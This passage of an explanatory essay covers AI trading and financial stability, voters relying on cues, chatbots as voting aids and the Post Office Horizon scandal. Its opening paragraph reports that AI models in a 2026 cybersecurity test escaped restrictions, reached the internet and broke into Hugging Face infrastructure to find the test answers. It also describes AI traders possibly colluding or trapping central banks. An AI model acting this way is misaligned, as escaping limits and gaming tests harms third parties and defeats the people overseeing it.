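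Brunnermeier also cites evidence that AI agents sometimes go beyond what people allow them to do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models taking a cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and had broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which hosts AI models, while looking for the test answers. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. The incident shows that an agent can get around a restriction, though people were able to work out afterwards what it had done.

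### Move 37

His main example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but its value became clear later, and it helped AlphaGo win.

By Brunnermeier's definition, understanding was asymmetric when AlphaGo made that move. The program evaluated the position correctly, while the experts could explain the move only as a mistake. The asymmetry ended once they worked out why the move was good. He concludes that an asymmetry can last only as long as nobody can translate the program's reasoning into human terms.

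However, the asymmetry disappeared only for that one move. People who could explain move 37 still could not predict AlphaGo's next surprising move, and in a market, explaining a trade afterward does not recover the money lost on it. In the fourth game of the same match, Lee in turn played a move that AlphaGo had not predicted, after which its play deteriorated and he won.

### When prices stop conveying information

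The two programs in the table also show how people can misread a price. When the programs compete, $12 of good news raises the price by $8. An outsider who knows how they trade can work out from the $8 rise that the news was worth $12. If the programs hold back, the same news raises the price by only $6, and an outsider who still assumes that they compete will conclude that the news was worth $9.

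Brunnermeier fears a market in which nobody can make this inference, because the traders' rules keep changing and no one can describe them. The constant change matters as much as the lack of a description. In the simulation of colluding traders, the programs' behavior had become stable, so the market maker could estimate what orders meant from thousands of past rounds without knowing anything about Q-learning.

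Hayek's manufacturer could respond sensibly to a rise in the price of tin without knowing its cause. But people who use prices to learn about the world need to know why they moved. An investor who can't tell whether a share has fallen because of bad news or because of a quirk in other traders' programs will hesitate to buy it, and if many investors hesitate, the price falls further. Central banks also study bond prices to learn how much inflation investors expect.

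AI traders can study every speech and set of minutes that a central bank has ever published, and Brunnermeier thinks they could use this knowledge to set traps. If enough investors borrow so heavily that higher interest rates would ruin them, the central bank may have to keep rates low to prevent a crisis, a situation economists call financial dominance. People have created something similar without planning it. In September 2022 a sudden fall in British government bond prices threatened pension funds that had used borrowed money. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall, just as it was preparing to sell bonds to help bring down inflation. Brunnermeier thinks AI traders might create such a situation deliberately, and that officials might recognise it only afterwards, as the commentators did with move 37. He offers no example of an AI that has done so.

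Brunnermeier also describes a feedback loop that could make these problems worse. As more AI agents trade with one another, people find the market harder to follow, so they hand more decisions to AI agents, which makes the market even harder to follow. People's skills also fade, as map-reading did once drivers had satellite navigation. Nobody has measured how strong this loop is. Brunnermeier lists measuring the gap between AI's understanding and society's as a task for future research, and he accepts that AI could also narrow the gap by teaching people.

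### Rules for markets that people can't follow

Brunnermeier's central proposal is to divide markets. Slow, simple orders would go to one venue and fast AI-driven orders to another, so that people could go on trading if the AI venue broke down. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice. But each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, which would make trading more expensive in normal times.

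He compares the two venues to watertight compartments in a ship, but they might not stay separate. In 2010, traders who profit from price gaps carried the crash from futures to shares within minutes. If such traders could operate between the two venues, a crash in one would spread to the other, but without them the same share might have two very different prices. A person in the slow venue could also still take every decision on an AI's advice.

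He considers an off switch for AI trading largely an illusion without a human venue. A program that owns bonds and has sold futures against them, so that gains on one offset losses on the other, has to trade continually to keep the two in balance. Switching it off would expose its owner to losses. If a regulator switched off all these programs at once, most of the market's buyers and sellers would disappear, because programs supply most of the standing offers. Human traders could not take over at short notice. A working fallback makes the switch more believable. Cash was the fallback for payments when a blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped card machines in April 2025. He agrees that shorter trading halts have proved useful, but AI traders could learn to trigger one deliberately to shut out their rivals.

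Another option is to require a person to approve any trade above a certain size. A threshold set too high would leave the AI unchecked when it matters most, while one set too low would lead people to approve everything without looking. Brunnermeier also sees a deeper problem, that nobody can usefully approve an action they don't understand. The person who signs would accept the blame for a bad trade that no one had controlled. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, that person lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

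He would also replace finely tuned regulations with strict, simple ones, because a cleverer opponent can exploit any detail in a rule. He admits that blunt rules penalise safe activities as well as dangerous ones, and he calls adopting them a retreat.

He suggests countering collusion by holding firms liable for outcomes, whether or not anyone intended them. A court would then need to know what profits competition would have produced. The researchers knew this because they had built the market, but profits 10 percent above that level would be hard to detect in real trading records. He also suggests executing orders in batches at random times and publishing less detailed prices, so that programs cannot detect which of them stopped colluding. The experiment that hid past prices supports this. But if the changes also made trading results more random, they might make the shared mistake more likely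 instead.

His most demanding proposal is that no company should release an AI model until financial supervisors have a more capable one, which they would presumably have to get from the same few companies that the rule would restrict.

Brunnermeier's advice would reverse decades of growing openness at central banks. He sees a case for revealing less because a predictable bank is easier to trap. But deliberate vagueness would no longer work because AI would find the pattern behind it, so he concludes that only genuine randomness within announced limits would be safe. A bank might announce, for example, that it will buy between £10 billion and £30 billion of bonds in a crisis, then choose the amount at random. This would keep traders from predicting the amount, but it would also leave voters unable to judge it, and a committee that bought too little could blame chance. The open letters and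 published votes that let Parliament question the Bank of England depend on decisions having reasons. Brunnermeier also suggests that central banks could lend and trade directly instead of through markets, but this would involve them in more choices about who gets money, which Tucker wanted them to avoid.

### The case that existing safeguards are enough

The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, gave the formal reply at Jackson Hole. At the 2005 symposium, he had warned that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, and several people in the room dismissed him. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”* (2026), Rajan praised the paper as timely but doubted that AI would make markets different in kind.

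Rajan first asked whether the contest would be between humans and AI or between two groups of humans who both use AI. A central bank could use its own models to predict what AI traders will do. Brunnermeier expects the asymmetry to remain, because officials who can't understand a trading model may not understand the model that checks it either, and two copies of one model will have the same blind spots. But officials can record a model's predictions and check how many come true without understanding the model. Rajan's point therefore seems strong for everyday questions, but it is weaker for financial crises, which are so rare that there may be no record to check.

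Rajan also asked whether humans are less opaque or better aligned with what others want from them. Nick Leeson hid losses from his employer, Barings, until they destroyed the bank in 1995. People have also colluded without leaving much evidence of an agreement. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Many dealers abandoned the habit soon after newspapers reported the finding, and their firms later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Christie and Schultz could see the pattern in the prices without knowing what any dealer was thinking. But the dealers feared exposure and a program doesn't, so a regulator would have to rely on the fear of the program's owner instead.

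Finance already has ways to deal with people whom nobody can read, and this was probably Rajan's most important point. He matched them to Brunnermeier's concerns:

- For behaviour that nobody can explain, there are capital, collateral and margins (deposits that cover possible losses).
- For agents whose aims differ from their employer's, there is supervision, and there are rules that make them share in the losses.
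- For traders who are simply much better than everyone else, there are limits on size and borrowing, and there is competition from a variety of other firms.

Suppose a broker finances a $100 million position for a fund whose strategy is secret, and demands a deposit, or margin, of $15 million. If the position loses 10 percent before the broker can sell it, the fund bears the whole loss. The broker can set the margin without knowing why the fund bought the assets, but it needs to know how far their price could fall in the time it takes to sell them, and whether the fund has borrowed elsewhere to buy more of the same. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos, whose traders were all human, collapsed after building up huge positions through several banks. The deposits were too small, and none of the banks knew the full amount of the positions. They lost more than $10 billion between them, about half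 of it at Credit Suisse.

Rajan thought the greatest danger might be AI traders all doing the same thing. He cited portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors automatically sold futures as prices fell, which added to the crash of October 1987. But he was not convinced that AI models would behave alike. He had asked three of them to write "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different poems. This is weak evidence about trading, since models that write different poems can still sell at the same time. The experiment with fund investors is better evidence for his view. He also noted that one of Brunnermeier's remedies, making AI systems interchangeable, might make models more alike. Banks could then switch suppliers if one failed, but they might depend on several suppliers of much the same model.

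His other objection was that the paper covered only the downside. AI might keep buying when people panic, and researchers may find ways to make models easier to explain. He wanted more experience and debate before anyone changed policy.

Rajan's safeguards can limit what a bank loses to a trader it doesn't understand, if someone sets them high enough. This makes bank failures a much less urgent concern in Brunnermeier's scenario. But collateral doesn't help a central bank interpret a bond price that no longer conveys information, or give a customer the reason for a decision.

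### How central bankers responded

The paper came near the end of the symposium, when most of the conversation was about government debt and Warsh's new way of communicating. Saphir of Reuters described its scenarios as dystopian and found central bankers more concerned with more immediate problems. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, told her that papers which "frame stark alternatives" can help people have a robust discussion. Warsh had been optimistic about AI in his speech the day before, asking when it would raise productivity and what it would mean for workers. The three lessons Angeloni drew from the meeting a week later concerned the cost of government debt, central bank communication and digital money.

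### What firms understand about their own AI

Officials don't have good data on how much financial firms already depend on systems they can't explain. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, that consistent data on the use of AI are scarce and that authorities have "an even more limited view" of lightly regulated firms. Many of the hedge funds and trading firms in Brunnermeier's scenario are lightly regulated.

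In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of nearly 120 firms about AI. Three-quarters were already using it. Only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46 percent said they partially understood them. The regulators attributed the gap largely to models that firms had bought from other companies.

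These answers are the firms' own judgments, and a bank's engineers and directors can mean different things by "complete understanding". Many of the systems also did fairly modest work. Firms said that 55 percent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The survey is more evidence that firms did not fully understand products they got from suppliers, a problem the suppliers could partly fix, than that nobody understood them.

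In the same survey, 84 percent of firms said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34 percent claimed to understand the technology completely. At least half of the firms therefore had someone accountable for AI without claiming a complete understanding of it. That may be acceptable for something as stable as aspirin, but it is harder to defend for a model that a supplier can change without telling the person accountable for it.

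## California's 1988 insurance ballot: voting without understanding

Unlike the people accountable for a bank's AI, voters aren't paid to learn about what they decide, and they often have to settle questions that few of them understand. On 8 November 1988, Californians voted on five rival, technical proposals to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia used the vote to test whether people who knew very little about the proposals could still vote as if they knew a lot.

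### Five plans for cheaper insurance

Insurance premiums in California were high and rising fast, and the state legislature was deadlocked. Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures, so several interest groups wrote their own proposals. *The Times Poll*, from the Los Angeles Times, lists each plan's sponsors and its support about two weeks before the vote. The ballot had 29 propositions.

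| Proposition | Sponsor | Some of what it would do | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 36% |
| 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | Limit lawyers' fees | 11% |
| 103 | Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate | Cut premiums by 20%, give discounts to good drivers, stop insurers penalising whole neighbourhoods | 50% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | No-fault insurance (each driver's own insurer pays), limit lawyers' fees | 28% |
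| 106 | Insurance industry | Limit lawyers' fees | 37% |

The campaigns spent more than $80 million. Most of it came from insurers, and some of the insurers' money went to groups that looked like consumer organisations. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), 81 percent of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing.

Only Nader's proposal passed, with 51 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Public’s Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*, insurers then argued in the state's Supreme Court that people had voted for it only because of the promised 20 percent cut, so the whole law should be struck down if the cut was invalid. In 1989 the court upheld most of the law but ruled that insurers must be able to earn a fair return. The law also created an elected insurance commissioner who has to approve rate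 increases, so voters who could not have assessed an insurer's accounts gave that job to an official they could remove.

### What the exit poll found

For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) questioned voters in the Los Angeles area as they left polling stations. He asked how they had voted, what they knew about the five proposals and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each.

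To measure detailed knowledge, he named four policies, such as no-fault insurance, and asked which of the five proposals would introduce each. He counted people as well informed if they got at least 10 of the 20 possible answers right. The table shows how many percentage points each group's vote differed from that of well-informed people who also knew the industry's position.

| Proposition | Knew the industry's position but few details | Knew the details but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
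|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

People who knew the insurance industry's position on Nader's proposal, but not the proposal's details, voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. People who knew neither voted very differently from that group. Knowing the industry's position seems to have mattered more than knowing the details.

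The match is probably overstated because the knowledge score was flawed. Leaving a wrong answer blank counted as correct, and 13 of the 20 correct answers were blanks, so almost half of people guessing at random would have counted as well informed. The pattern is less striking but still holds if the score instead adds one for each proposal a person correctly names and subtracts one for each mistake. Those who knew only the industry's position are then 3 to 8 points from the best-informed group, while those who knew neither the industry's position nor the proposals are 11 to 36 points away.

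An exit poll also can't show that knowing the industry's position caused people to vote as they did. Those who knew it may already have been more interested in politics. Lupia measured whether people voted as they would have with more information, which leaves open whether the best-informed voters chose well.

### Why an opponent can be a good guide

Political scientists call information like the industry's position a cue. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a voter should rely on one. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the theory.

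Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is equally likely to help or hurt her, and an adviser knows which. The adviser tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests oppose hers. If *c* is the probability that they share interests, the advice is right with probability *c*, so it is worthless when *c* is 0.5. In the full model, too, she learns something only if *c* is above 0.5 and the adviser might know more than she does.

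Institutions can make up for a lack of trust. If there is a probability *v* that a fact-checker will reveal the truth before she votes, she ends up with the right answer with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*.

If the adviser is probably hostile (*c* = 0.3) and the fact-checker works 60 percent of the time, that is 72 percent. A large enough penalty for lying has a similar effect. Lupia and McCubbins tested these ideas by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Before predicting, people heard advice from someone who might earn money when they were wrong. They could safely follow this advice when lying was costly or somebody might check it.

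Many drivers used the insurers as a guide to what to vote against. Drivers could assume that insurers wanted higher profits and had read all five proposals carefully. This is an unusual version of Hardwig's chain of trust, because the expert at the end of the chain is an opponent.

Voting against an opponent's position works only if the opponent can't easily fake that position. If insurers had known that drivers would always do the opposite, they could have pretended to oppose a law they liked. Spending more than $60 million on a pretence would have been risky, so the spending made their position believable. But voters had to be able to find out who was paying, so the groups that looked like consumer organisations mattered. Lupia had already warned in his 1991 dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that without credible cues, rational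 people can vote for the result they like least, and that rich interests can take advantage of this.

### A second exit poll, with a different result

In November 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities spent nearly $30 million opposing it. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego. Unlike Lupia, they first asked people whether they favoured much more renewable energy even if their bills went up. They could then check whether people had voted in line with that preference.

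People who knew the utilities' position did about as well as people who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted. But neither group did measurably better than people who knew nothing. About 36 percent of those who favoured renewable energy voted against the measure, while only 12.5 percent of the others voted for it. Burnett and colleagues think many people vote no when a proposal confuses them.

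The poll could easily have missed a moderate effect, since only about 17 of the people in the main analysis answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Some supporters of renewable energy may also have had good reasons to think this law was badly designed. Still, the result makes it harder to treat Lupia's finding as a general rule. And voting no when confused is fairly safe only if the status quo is tolerable.

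### Lippmann, Dewey and the shoe that pinches

Lupia's study bears on what the journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) about the public's role in government. Lippmann argued that no citizen could know enough to have a sensible opinion on every public question, and that no amount of education would change this. In his view, insiders run things, and outsiders can only side with one group of insiders or another, using simple signs such as whether a party to a dispute is willing to let others examine its claims. For Lippmann, popular government essentially meant supporting those in power when things go well and their opponents when things go badly.

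The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this description but thought Lippmann gave up too early. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best "that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. He argued that experts who never hear from the public become a class with interests of their own. Dewey thought people needed to be able to judge how other people's research affected their common concerns, even if most would never do research themselves, and that better discussion and freer inquiry could teach them to do so.

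California's drivers fit both accounts. They knew their premiums were a problem, but they faced five rival proposals for fixing it, and most picked one using the kind of simple sign Lippmann had in mind. The campaign gave little support to Dewey's hopes, because the advertising left most people more confused.

The two men also disagreed about how much people have to understand. Lippmann's voters need only notice that things are going badly, while Dewey's must be able to connect the harm they feel with its cause once an expert has explained it, which Harari's horse could never do. If nobody could explain an AI-run financial system, people could still vote as Lippmann suggested, but Dewey's kind of public discussion would have no explanations to draw on.

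### What ignorance does to elections

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to test whether shortcuts make up for voters' ignorance. He estimated the votes of well-informed people of a given age, income, religion and so on, and assumed that less informed people with the same characteristics would have voted the same way if they had known as much.

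On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from this fully informed estimate. Someone who would have had a 70 percent chance of voting Democratic if fully informed might actually have had a 60 or 80 percent chance. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes this as about halfway between fully informed voting and tossing a coin.

Individual mistakes would matter little if they cancelled out, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how they might. If 10,001 people each have a 51 percent chance of being right, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a tenth of them believe the same false advertisement and all vote the wrong way, only about 46 percent of the whole group will be right, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

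Bartels found that voters' mistakes only partly cancelled out. Sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have if voters had been fully informed, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. The average effect on the result was three points, which is enough to decide a close election.

His estimate assumes that informed and uninformed people with similar backgrounds want the same things, but people who follow politics closely may differ in ways a survey doesn't record. Using a different statistical method, Jasjeet Sekhon found that poorly informed people in established democracies vote like their better-informed fellow citizens, while those in new democracies do not. If he is right, shortcuts may work only where parties, newspapers and interest groups have had time to build reputations.

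### Blaming presidents for sharks and droughts

Voters may not manage even the little that Lippmann's rule requires of them. In July 1916 sharks killed four people off New Jersey. Tourists fled, leaving some resorts with three-quarters of their rooms empty in high season. In their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, Christopher Achen and Bartels calculated that President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November fell by about 3 percentage points in the four shore counties that depended on tourism, compared with the rest of the state. They also found that throughout the twentieth century, the president's party lost votes in states that had suffered droughts or unusually wet weather.

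Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined every fatal shark attack in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and found no systematic effect on voting. They also compared vote shifts in coastal and inland counties in elections where shark attacks were not a factor. The shifts differed by a statistically significant amount in 27 percent of these comparisons, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent.

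Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed sharks generally influence elections. Voters punish a president when an event costs them money and somebody blames the president for it, and both happened in 1916. They dismissed the coastal comparisons because everyone knows coastal counties have their own politics. Their answer is reasonable, but it weakens their case, because the shore counties might have turned against Wilson for another local reason. The evidence on droughts is broader and does not depend on one summer in New Jersey.

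Some of this punishment could be sensible if voters are judging how well a government responded. But in 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not on preparation, although preparation saved far more money.

Party loyalty can also distort what people think has happened. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under the Republican president Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. A central bank's critics and defenders could disagree in the same way about whether it had hit a published target. Voters also give most weight to the economy in the election year, so a government can gain by timing good news to arrive before the vote and bad news after it.

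This evidence suggests that voters' ability to judge results is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because they also have to connect a result with whoever caused it. Elections can still act as a check. Voters removed governments during the Depression, and leaders who expect to be removed after a disaster have a reason to avoid one.

### Finding out that one can't explain a policy

Many people don't realise they need a cue, so they don't look for one. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After the participants had to explain, step by step, how two of the policies worked, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

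Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against), the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. A second experiment suggested that explaining how a policy works moderated people's opinions, while listing reasons for or against it did not.

Only the first finding has held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with more than 1,000 people in all. Participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who had explained a policy took more extreme positions, if anything. So people can discover that they don't understand a policy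 and remain just as sure that they support it. This is some evidence against Dewey's hope that inquiry would improve opinions, though typing alone for a few minutes is a poor substitute for public discussion.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Chatbots seem to offer a way around this, because they can summarise every party's programme in seconds and match it to what a voter wants. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four well-known chatbots against Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that compare a voter's answers on political issues with the parties' positions.

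According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots named one of the same two parties as the best match more than 56 percent of the time, and one chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) identified the parties as the far-right PVV, with 30 percent, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25 percent. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots almost never suggested some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to voters who agreed with those parties on everything. They also rarely suggested the liberal party D66, which went on to finish narrowly first.

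The authority did not think anyone had biased the chatbots deliberately. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) quotes the authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, as warning against them because "their operation is unclear and difficult to verify". In Lupia's terms, a voter can't tell which way the advice leans, whereas California's drivers knew the insurers' bias and could allow for it. A chatbot's bias may also differ from one country or model to the next. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested popular chatbots on questions from the 2022 Danish election, and found that they favoured certain parties and tended to be centrist or left of centre. None favoured both ends of the political spectrum, as the Dutch chatbots apparently did.

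Condorcet's argument gives another reason for concern about voters consulting the same chatbot. They may all make the same mistake, whereas people who misread party programmes on their own will make many different ones.

The older websites are not neutral either. Suppose a site asks four questions with answers from 1 to 5. Party A is one step away from a voter on all four, while party B agrees with her on three and is three steps away on the fourth. If the site adds up the differences, B is closer, by 3 to 4. If it squares them first, so that large disagreements count for more, A is closer, by 4 to 9. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote that found small choices like this can substantially change the recommendations. But an outsider who knows the formula and the parties' answers can redo the calculation. A chatbot could offer much the same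 protection if it looked up the parties' published answers and showed its calculation, instead of producing a recommendation directly.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

A company could also bias a chatbot on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once because the attempt was so clumsy.

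Chatbots can be persuasive in conversations about politics. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A much larger British study that month, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, found that chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A fact-checker would therefore be most useful when a chatbot makes many claims, which is also when checking takes the most work.

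Hidden persuasion in everyday use seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This had little effect on their views. Velez points out that the earlier experiments measured how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. The result is less reassuring about voting advice, because someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has started such a conversation.

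## The Post Office and Robodebt: officials who trusted a computer

Voters can ignore a chatbot they distrust, but it is much harder to ignore a computer when the officials who trust it can prosecute people or take their money. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted branch operators over shortfalls that often came from errors in its accounting software, which few of the managers, lawyers and judges involved understood. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money back from welfare recipients based on a simple division that some officials knew could give the wrong answer.

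### From a software error to a conviction

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu, across its branches. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, entered every sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

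A fault discovered in 2015 in the Scottish town of Dalmellington made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. A member of staff was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small branch when the screen seemed to freeze. She kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. The recorded total reached £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar duplicates from the previous five years.

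Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, had no such explanation. In 2003 Horizon showed a £2,000 shortfall in her accounts, which doubled to £4,000 when she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office made her repay it, but more shortfalls followed. At the end of each accounting period, she could not open the next day unless she made up the difference or confirmed that the cash was there, so she began confirming cash she did not have.

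In 2006 auditors found a shortfall of about £36,000 in the subpostmistress's accounts. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it anyway. It dropped the charge when she agreed to repay the money and plead guilty to false accounting. She had signed false accounts, but only because the Post Office would not accept that the original figures might be wrong. Nobody seems to have established which fault caused the shortfall. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021.

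Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon software, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself as private prosecutions, which English law allows. The organisation that owned the software and claimed the missing money therefore also decided whom to charge.

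### The presumption that a computer works

English law once required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. David Allen Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that this reversed an older common-law rule, under which courts presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly unless someone produced evidence that they were not.

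In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 because it thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by mistakes in the data people entered. Computer Weekly revealed that the Post Office had written to the Commission in 1995 strongly supporting the change. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the old presumption returned the following year. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

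The prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but once it produced a Horizon printout, the accused had to find evidence that the printout was wrong. That evidence was mostly in Fujitsu's error logs, and a subpostmaster who didn't know which fault had affected her branch would not have known which logs to request.

Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked for more data before her trial in October 2010. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They noted that it might affect ongoing legal cases, but nobody told her lawyers. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, reminded the House of Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison, on her son's tenth birthday (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom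 contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*).

It is less clear how much the presumption mattered. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It may have worked mainly as a shared assumption, which would survive a change in the law. Poor disclosure also did a lot of the damage, since even a sceptical judge can't weigh a bug report that the prosecution has withheld.

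The presumption also encourages courts to confuse how often the software is right overall with how often it is right when it reports a shortfall. A court needs the second figure, which can be much lower. Suppose 11,000 branches balance their books once a month, and the software produces a false shortfall in 0.1 percent of cases. That is 11 false shortfalls a month. If five subpostmasters a month steal from the till, then 11 of the 16 shortfalls, or 69 percent, are false, even though the software is right 99.9 percent of the time. Innocent mistakes at the counter would reduce the share of thefts further.

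### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

In December 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records from outside the branch without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office had agreed to settle the claim for £57.75 million just before the judgment, but most of the money went to legal costs and the claimants' funders.

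A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but maintained the "fiction" that its data were always accurate. It also found that 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

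Some Fujitsu engineers knew a good deal about Horizon's bugs, and some Post Office staff knew that it had bugs, so it would be wrong to say that nobody understood the system. In Brunnermeier's terms, the knowledge was scattered across a group, but the institutions that should have detected errors and imposed consequences failed. Judges and juries relied on Post Office witnesses, who relied on Fujitsu, and Fujitsu's warnings did not reach the courtroom. The subpostmasters, like Dewey's wearer of the shoe, could tell that something was wrong, but the helpline told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

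### Quashing the convictions

The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions in bulk when it became law on 24 May 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Overturning so many court verdicts at once was an extraordinary step for Parliament, but individual appeals would have taken years, and many subpostmasters no longer trusted the courts enough to appeal.

The Act left out cases that the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts these at about 100 and reports complaints about how slowly the department is reviewing them. The Act also left out convictions based on Capture, an earlier program that ran on individual computers. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, which was brought on behalf of a woman who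 had died.

The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation, but in 2026 a committee of MPs was still pressing it to clear the remaining claims in one of the schemes by the end of the year. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

### Reform of the presumption in 2026

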